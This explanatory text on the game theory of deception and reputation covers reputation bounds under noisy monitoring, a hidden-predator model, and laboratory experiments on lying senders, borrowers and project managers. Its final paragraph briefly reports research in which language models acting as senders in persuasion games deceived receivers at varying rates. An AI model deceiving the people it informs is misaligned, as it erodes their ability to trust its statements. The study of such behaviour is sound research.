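$$x\ln 0.8+(1-x)\ln 1.2=0,$$

which gives $x=0.45$. She also gets every good project approved, so she averages $\tfrac13+\tfrac23\times0.45=0.63$. If the committed type lied about only 20 per cent of bad projects, the payoff would be 0.56. The binding rule would give her 2/3, and a builder whose type everybody knows gets at most 1/3.

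For any fixed degree of patience, copying a committed type that lies nearly half of the time can be almost useless to the sender, even though that type seems the best one to copy. The two types then behave so similarly that neither a lie nor an honest rejection changes her reputation much, so the threat of losing it no longer restrains her. Her payoff falls back towards 1/3 unless her reputation starts out extremely high.

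### A predator that hides in natural noise

In *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026), the receiver doesn't know whether there is a deceiver. The receiver is prey in a forest that is either safe or contains a predator. In a safe forest, a noise occurs each period with a fixed probability, independently of the past. A predator can take a step towards its prey in each period, and a step always makes a noise. It steps whenever nature makes a noise, since that noise hides the step completely, and it may also step when nature is silent. More steps give it a better chance of capturing inattentive prey. Vigilant prey is safe but gets a lower payoff.

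Suppose vigilance is worth 0.7 to the prey, while inattention is worth 1 if the prey escapes capture and 0 if it doesn't. If the prey believes the probability that a predator is present is at most 0.3, it can relax even if a predator would be certain to attack and succeed. A perfectly patient predator can then wait as long as it likes and move only when natural noise hides it, so the prey gets no evidence of its presence.

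If the prey starts out more worried, the predator has to make it relax. In the strategy that Noor and Payró propose, the predator steps so often during natural silences that the prey expects a dangerous forest to be loud. One silence then lowers the belief in danger to exactly 0.3, and from then on the predator moves only under cover. If $\mu$ is the current belief in danger, this requires stepping in a silence with probability

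$$1-\frac{0.3\,(1-\mu)}{0.7\,\mu}.$$

Each noise raises the prey's belief, so the predator must step more often in the next silence for one silence to have the same effect. The table starts from a belief of 0.5 and assumes nature makes a noise half the time.

| Noises in a row so far | Belief in danger | Chance that the predator steps in a silence | Chance that the next period is noisy, with a predator |
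|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In a safe forest the last column would always be 0.50. The sign of this strategy is therefore a streak that becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts.

Noor and Payró present the strategy as an equilibrium, but their argument requires that a silence is certain to come eventually, and it isn't. Multiplying the chances in the last column over an endless streak gives a probability of 0.57 that the silence never comes and the prey becomes certain of danger. No other strategy can solve this problem, because when there is a predator, the prey's belief in danger can't fall on average, so it can't be certain to end below where it started.

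The predator would also do better by moving only under natural noise from the start, because the silence would then be certain to come. One-shot tests miss this because, after any streak, the predator can still decide to hold back later, so one more step in a silence seems to do it no harm. In endless games, those tests rely on a continuity condition that fails when a player is perfectly patient.

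Another of their results avoids this problem. Suppose the prey is worried enough at the start, ignores a certain number of noises and then becomes watchful some of the time. The predator cannot step in early silences at a constant positive rate, because after a long silence the prey would then conclude that the forest was safe and never become watchful. As a silence lengthens, the chance that it continues must therefore come arbitrarily close to the natural rate.

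### What patience guarantees

*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) gives general bounds on a long-lived player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy evidence. As she becomes more patient, the bounds approach the payoff she could get by publicly committing to her best strategy.

The earlier limit on how often the truth can surprise a receiver shows why, although under noise it holds only on average. Let $T(e)$ be the probability of evidence $e$ from a truthful sender and $P(e)$ the probability that the receiver gives it. If she always tells the truth, the logarithm of his belief that she is the truthful type rises on average by

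$$D=\sum_e T(e)\ln\frac{T(e)}{P(e)}$$

in each stage. The belief cannot exceed 1, so the expected sum of all these rises is at most $\ln(1/r_1)$, where $r_1$ is the starting belief.

Suppose again that $r_1=0.2$ and that receivers trust the sender only if they think she is at least 70 per cent likely to be telling the truth. With the detector above, a truthful sender sets off an alarm with probability 0.3, while a receiver who doesn't trust her expects an alarm with probability above 0.48. $D$ is then at least 0.067, so on average there are at most 24 stages in which receivers don't trust her, compared with four when receivers learn the truth. If trust is worth 1 per stage, her average payoff is at least 0.76 with a discount factor of 0.99 and at least 0.976 with a discount factor of 0.999.

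For the guarantee to hold, receivers must give some positive probability to the committed type that the sender wants to copy, and the evidence must distinguish her strategies statistically. If the detector's hit rate equalled its false-alarm rate, $D$ would be 0 and the argument would give no bound. She must also be patient enough that the early stages without trust matter little.

### Why the reputation does not last

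The second result, proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003; published in *Econometrica* in 2004), is that a strategic player cannot keep a false reputation forever under noisy observation. One of the paper's examples fits a seller who works honestly or cheats while each new customer decides whether to trust her.

| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
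|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | Seller 2, customer 3 | Seller 0, customer 2 |
| Seller cheats | Seller 3, customer 0 | Seller 1, customer 1 |

Cheating always earns the seller 1 more in the current period. Customers don't see whether she cheated. Suppose they see only a public signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if she was honest and 0.3 if she cheated. If everybody knows that she is strategic, even a very patient seller can average at most 1.83. If customers think she might be a committed type who is always honest, a patient enough seller gets nearly 2 in every equilibrium. If they think she might be a committed type who is honest slightly more than half the time, she can get nearly 2.5.

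Yet customers almost surely eventually learn that she is strategic. Consider an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the customers' belief about her. If the strategic seller were certain to be honest in some period, the signal would carry no information about her type and the belief would not change. She would then have no reason to be honest, so she must cheat with some probability in every period. The signals therefore remain informative, and the belief that she is the committed type falls to zero.

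The proof for other equilibria uses a similar idea. The receiver's beliefs must eventually settle, so after some point one more signal hardly changes them. A small amount of cheating then barely harms the sender's reputation, but many small amounts together reveal her type.

This result also requires every signal to be possible after every action, since otherwise a single signal could expose the seller, and fear of this could keep her honest forever. Over time, customers must be able to infer her action from the frequencies of the signals. They must have a single best response to the committed type's behaviour, and that behaviour must not be part of an equilibrium of the single-round game. If the seller gained nothing by cheating, for example, her reputation for honesty could last. When the committed type itself randomises, the result holds even if customers see every action, so the builder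 who copies a sometimes dishonest type also eventually loses her reputation.

The two results are compatible because they take different limits. Fudenberg and Levine fix the receivers' initial doubt and make the player more patient, so that the stages after she has lost her reputation contribute little to her average payoff. Cripps and colleagues fix both the doubt and her patience and let the number of stages grow. The first result also concerns only her payoff and doesn't imply that she will be honest.

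Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs a way to renew doubt about the player's type. For instance, if a business might pass to a new owner at any time, customers could never become permanently sure whom they were dealing with.

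## How people play these games, compared with the equilibrium

In the equilibrium of the report game with a key weight of 5 and $\alpha=1/5$, about 14 per cent of malevolent senders tell the truth four times and then lie in the key period. When Ettinger and Jehiel had people play the game, 28 per cent of malevolent senders did this. They earned more than those who lied earlier, although in equilibrium malevolent senders earn the same whenever they first lie.

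### The experiment

Ettinger and Jehiel ran 23 sessions in a Paris laboratory between 2007 and 2019, with 417 subjects, most of them undergraduates. In each baseline session, ten subjects were receivers and eight were malevolent senders. Two computer programs that always told the truth played the benevolent senders. The subjects played the twenty-period game five times, with new random pairs each time.

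Receivers knew that one sender in five was a machine and that human senders would lie, on average, in ten of their twenty messages. They did not know what the human senders earned money for. To keep the stated average true, the computer gave each human sender an allowance of 9, 10 or 11 false messages. Once she had used up her false messages or her true ones, she had to send the other kind, so she chose when to lie but not how often. In the 2016 working paper, Ettinger and Jehiel calculate that the equilibrium frequency of the deceptive tactic is still about 0.13 with this allowance.

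Thirteen more sessions varied the rules. The table gives the share of malevolent senders who used the tactic.

| Treatment | Sessions | Equilibrium prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| One sender in ten is a machine | 3 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Key period has weight 10 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Game ends after period 5 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

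In equilibrium, the tactic becomes about half as common when the share of machines halves, and more common when the key weight doubles. In the experiment, halving the share of machines made little difference to how common the tactic was, and the tactic was less common when the key weight doubled.

The baseline figure of 28 per cent is also too high for any key weight, because the equilibrium limit is 25 per cent when $\alpha=1/5$. At 28 per cent, a receiver was more likely to meet a human who used the tactic (0.224) than a machine (0.2). If every malevolent sender with a clean record lied in period 5, the receiver's best distance there would have been 0.53.

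The receivers' average distance was much smaller. After a clean record, it fell slowly from 0.33 in period 1 to a little over 0.285 in period 5, with hardly any change between periods 4 and 5. In the equilibrium it falls to 0.083 and then jumps to 0.354. Over the first five periods, senders who used the tactic earned 3.61 on average, and those who lied earlier earned 2.92. (The experiment multiplied all payoffs by 100.)

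Even the early liars earned more than the equilibrium payoff of 2.38. Receivers who had caught a lie kept an average distance of 0.475, close to the equilibrium's 1/2, but their individual choices varied widely. The working paper suggests that many were trying to guess the state. Against a sender who lies half the time, a receiver who chooses 0 or 1 loses 1/2 per unit of weight on average, while one who chooses 1/2 loses 1/4.

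### Receivers who know only the average

Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results with analogy-based sequential equilibrium, a concept they introduced in 2010. In such an equilibrium, some players group many of their opponent's decision points together. They know the opponent's average behaviour across the group and act as if the opponent behaved that way at every point in it. The average has to be correct given how everybody actually plays.

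The coarse receiver, our earlier example of faulty updating, lumps together all the decisions of human senders. His distance after four true messages is 0.1, which means he gives the fifth message a 90 per cent chance of being true, whereas the receiver in the sequential equilibrium gives it 65 per cent. A lie in the key period therefore earns the sender 4.05 against the coarse receiver and 2.09 against the equilibrium receiver.

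A coarse sender lumps together all the receiver's reactions, so she sees no link between her messages and his later trust, and she lies half of the time, at random. In the version that Ettinger and Jehiel fit to the data, three quarters of the players on each side are coarse, and the rest are rational and know these proportions.

| Receiver's distance after a clean record | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
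|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 0.386 | 0.309 | 0.204 | 0.083 | 0.354 |
| Coarse receiver | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| Rational receiver among coarse ones | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.500 |

A rational sender always uses the deceptive tactic. She earns 0.36 from her four truths, and her lie earns her 4.05 against a coarse receiver or 1.25 against a rational one. Her expected total is 3.71, compared with 2.36 if she lied in period 1. Ettinger and Jehiel calculate that the tactic remains her best choice until the share of rational players reaches about 57 per cent.

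The rational receiver copies the coarse receiver for four periods and becomes wary in the fifth. Copying raises his expected loss by less than 0.015 in each period. If he behaved differently, he would reveal that he is rational, and a rational sender would change her plan before the key period.

The equilibrium lying rate is one half even without the allowance. If malevolent senders lied more than half of the time on average, coarse receivers would keep a distance above 1/2 from every exposed sender. A rational sender would then tell the truth in every period after her first lie, and since there are at least fifteen such periods, the average would fall below one half. The reverse argument rules out an average below one half.

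### How well it fits

If a quarter of senders are rational, the tactic should have a frequency of $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\times\tfrac1{32}=0.27$, because one coarse sender in 32 also follows it by chance. This agreement with the baseline is weak evidence for Ettinger and Jehiel's concept, because they chose the share of rational players to match the baseline. They acknowledge that this gives their concept an extra degree of freedom.

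The receivers' choices provide a better test. Of the receivers who heard four true messages, 57 per cent moved closer to the message or stayed as close in every period up to and including the fifth, as coarse receivers should. Another 24 per cent moved closer until period 4 but became warier in period 5, as rational receivers should. The first group had an expected payoff of 6.15 over the five periods, and the second had 6.95. This difference almost exactly matches the predicted one, $5\times(0.5-0.1)^2=0.8$. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 1/2 would have been sure of 6.75, so the first group would have done better by ignoring the messages.

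The analogy-based concept also implies that the tactic's frequency should stay near 0.27 when the key weight rises or the share of machines falls. The frequency did stay near 0.27 with fewer machines. With a key weight of 10 it fell to 0.19, much closer to the equilibrium's 0.18, although the equilibrium predicts a change in the opposite direction. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that receivers pay more attention to a heavier key period, and 30 per cent of them did become warier in it. When receivers knew the senders' payoffs, the frequency was again 0.19, significantly above the equilibrium's 0.14 but still below 0.27. Even so, the analogy-based concept described the senders' overall behaviour in the first five periods much better than the equilibrium did.

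Neither equilibrium concept explains the sessions that ended with the key period. The last fifteen periods don't affect play in the first five in the sequential equilibrium, and they affect it only slightly in the analogy-based one. Yet when Ettinger and Jehiel removed those periods, the tactic's frequency fell to 5 per cent. Senders behaved almost as if they were tossing a coin in every period, which would produce the tactic 3 per cent of the time. Receivers were also more suspicious, with average distances between 0.38 and 0.44.

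Senders in these short games had no allowance of lies, but this probably doesn't explain the fall. The working paper also reports four sessions of the twenty-period game without an allowance, in which human senders lied 46 per cent of the time and 28 per cent used the tactic. Ettinger and Jehiel tentatively suggest that people are less likely to expect naive reasoning from others when the key period is also the last, but say they have no good account of these data.

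Experience made receivers warier. In the last two rounds of the baseline sessions, 3 per cent of receivers who had never met a sender using the tactic became warier in the key period, against 30 per cent of those who had. The effect was stronger in sessions where receivers knew the senders' payoffs, with 16 per cent of the first group and 57 per cent of the second becoming warier over all rounds. In those sessions the tactic earned about 3.8 in the first two rounds, compared with 2.6 to 3.0 for other plans, but from the third round on it had no significant advantage. Analogy-based equilibrium therefore describes newcomers better than experienced players, and Ettinger and Jehiel point out that outside the laboratory new people keep replacing experienced ones.

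### Reputation games in the laboratory

Sequential equilibrium predicted play better in an earlier experiment on a game like the chain-store game. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had a borrower face a lender in each of eight periods. The lender could lend or refuse, and the borrower could repay a loan or default. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but there was a small known probability that a borrower earned more by repaying. Lenders wanted to lend only if they expected repayment. In equilibrium, as in the chain-store game, the ordinary borrower repays early on to look like the other type, then defaults increasingly often towards the end.

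After many repetitions of the eight-period game, people played roughly the sequential equilibrium, except that borrowers repaid later into the game and more often than in equilibrium. Camerer and Weigelt showed that this was rational if lenders privately added a "homemade" prior of 0.17 to the stated probability that a borrower preferred to repay. Lenders might do this if they suspect that some people repay out of decency, whatever the experimenter pays them.

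In the chain-store game with $b=1/2$, an addition of this size raises the prior from 0.1 to 0.27. This keeps out entrants 3 and 2 as well as the earlier ones, so the reputation holds until the last stage.

A homemade prior can also make the theory hard to refute, because the analyst estimates it from the behaviour it is meant to explain. *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* (Neral and Ochs, 1992) tested the theory by changing the borrowers' payoffs in a version of the same game. As in the chain-store game, changing one side's payoffs should alter the other side's mixing probabilities.

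Neral and Ochs found much the same behaviour as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but in the opposite direction to the theoretical prediction. Homemade priors could not explain this, and Camerer and Weigelt's estimate of the size of the prior was inconsistent with the estimates from the new data.

Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, then tried to improve the theory by assuming that players expect mistakes. In his model, any chosen action has a small chance of being replaced by a random one, and nobody can tell when this has happened. A single default therefore no longer proves that the borrower is the ordinary type, so a borrower with a good record can survive one. These mistakes resemble the trembles that define consistency, except that their probability does not shrink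 to zero. Schmidt fitted this model and several others to data from the earlier experiments. Some modifications explained the departures from sequential equilibrium quite well, but the size of the modification needed varied from one experimental design to another.

Ettinger and Jehiel see this literature as broadly favourable to sequential equilibrium. They also note that in a chain-store experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), behaviour departed from the prediction near the end of the game, in the stages where the equilibrium requires players to randomise.

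Two differences between the games may help to explain why the equilibrium predicted play better in the lending game than in the report game. An ordinary borrower gains from looking reliable in every period in which he gets a loan, so copying the reliable type is an obvious plan, while a malevolent sender has to work out when to stop looking reliable. Camerer and Weigelt's subjects also played the lending game many times, whereas subjects in the baseline report game played only five times.

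### Lies that nobody can prove

In the experiments so far, everyone could see whether a sender had lied or a borrower had defaulted. Tergiman and Villeval (2019), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, studied what happens when liars can choose how easy their lies are to detect. Their experiment had 579 subjects, 396 of them in the four main treatments. It had no machine that always told the truth, so any honest type existed only in the investors' beliefs.

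In each period a project manager sees three cards, each of which has a star with probability 1/2, and reports a number of stars to an investor. The investor has 100 tokens and either keeps them or invests them all. The computer then draws one of the three cards and shows it to both. An investment returns 300 tokens if the card has a star and 30 if it is blank. The manager earns 230 tokens if the investor invests and 30 otherwise, whatever the card shows. They play 27 periods, knowing only that there will be between 20 and 40.

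An announcement of three stars is provably false if the drawn card is blank. A blank card is certain if there are no stars, and its chance is two in three if there is one star and one in three if there are two. A false announcement of two stars is always deniable, since two stars are compatible with either card. The next table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each kind of lie when they had the opportunity.

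| Lie | Chance of detection | New investor each period | Same investor throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces three, has none | 1 | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Announces three, has one | 2/3 | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Announces three, has two | 1/3 | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Deniable lie | 0 | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Reputation almost eliminated the riskiest lies but had little effect on deniable ones. Among managers who lied at least once and always faced the same investor, 47 per cent told only deniable lies and announced three stars whenever they had them. Over 92 per cent of all managers lied at least once, so few had a strong aversion to lying as such. Most managers who met a new investor each period were also willing to tell lies that could expose them.

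After catching a lie, investors in fixed pairs invested only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent after periods without a detected lie. When investors met a new manager each period, the figures were 54 and 62 per cent, and the difference was not significant. An investor who ignores the announcement expects 165 tokens from investing and 100 from keeping his money, so a risk-neutral one should invest in every period. In the equilibrium without honest types, a manager therefore has no reason to fear being caught, but managers in fixed pairs had good reason to avoid it because investors were willing to punish lies at their own expense.

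A deniable lie still leaves statistical evidence. Suppose a manager announces three stars when he has three and two stars otherwise. He announces two stars seven times in eight, compared with three times in eight for an honest manager. By Bayes' rule, an announcement of two followed by a blank card multiplies the odds that he is this kind of liar rather than honest by 4. Even if the card has a star, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, because an honest manager would often have announced fewer stars. The managers in fixed pairs were more careful. When they had one star, they admitted it half of the time and announced two 46 per cent of the time. Two stars made up 54 per cent of their announcements, against 38 per cent for honest managers, so each announcement of two was only weak evidence of lying.

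Competition did not make managers more honest. When two managers competed for one investor and the computer formed new groups each period, 60 per cent of announcements were false, against 50 per cent without competition. With fixed groups, 33 per cent were false with competition and 31 per cent without. In theory, two managers competing for the same investor could both tell the truth in the early periods, but 28 per cent of them lied in the first period. Tergiman and Villeval found that their conclusions also held when the game had no fixed end.

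Counting false statements misses people who deceive by telling the truth, as the malevolent sender does for four periods. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024) studied a single-round version in *Who's the deceiver?*, where a sender may tell the truth because she expects the receiver to do the opposite of what she recommends. The established method detects such senders by asking them what they expect the receiver to do, but some hide their intentions when they answer. The researchers therefore added a second game, in which each sender's message alone decided the outcome. Comparing her two messages showed whether she wanted the receiver to get the worse option. They classified 62.5 per cent of senders as intending to deceive, compared with 49.1 per cent under the established method.

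In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play five-stage persuasion games, such as one in which a professor recommends students to an employer who remembers earlier recommendations. The researchers trained the players by repeatedly searching for better prompts, without changing the models themselves. The sender's rate of deception rose and fell several times as the receiver began to retaliate, then settled at a relatively low level.
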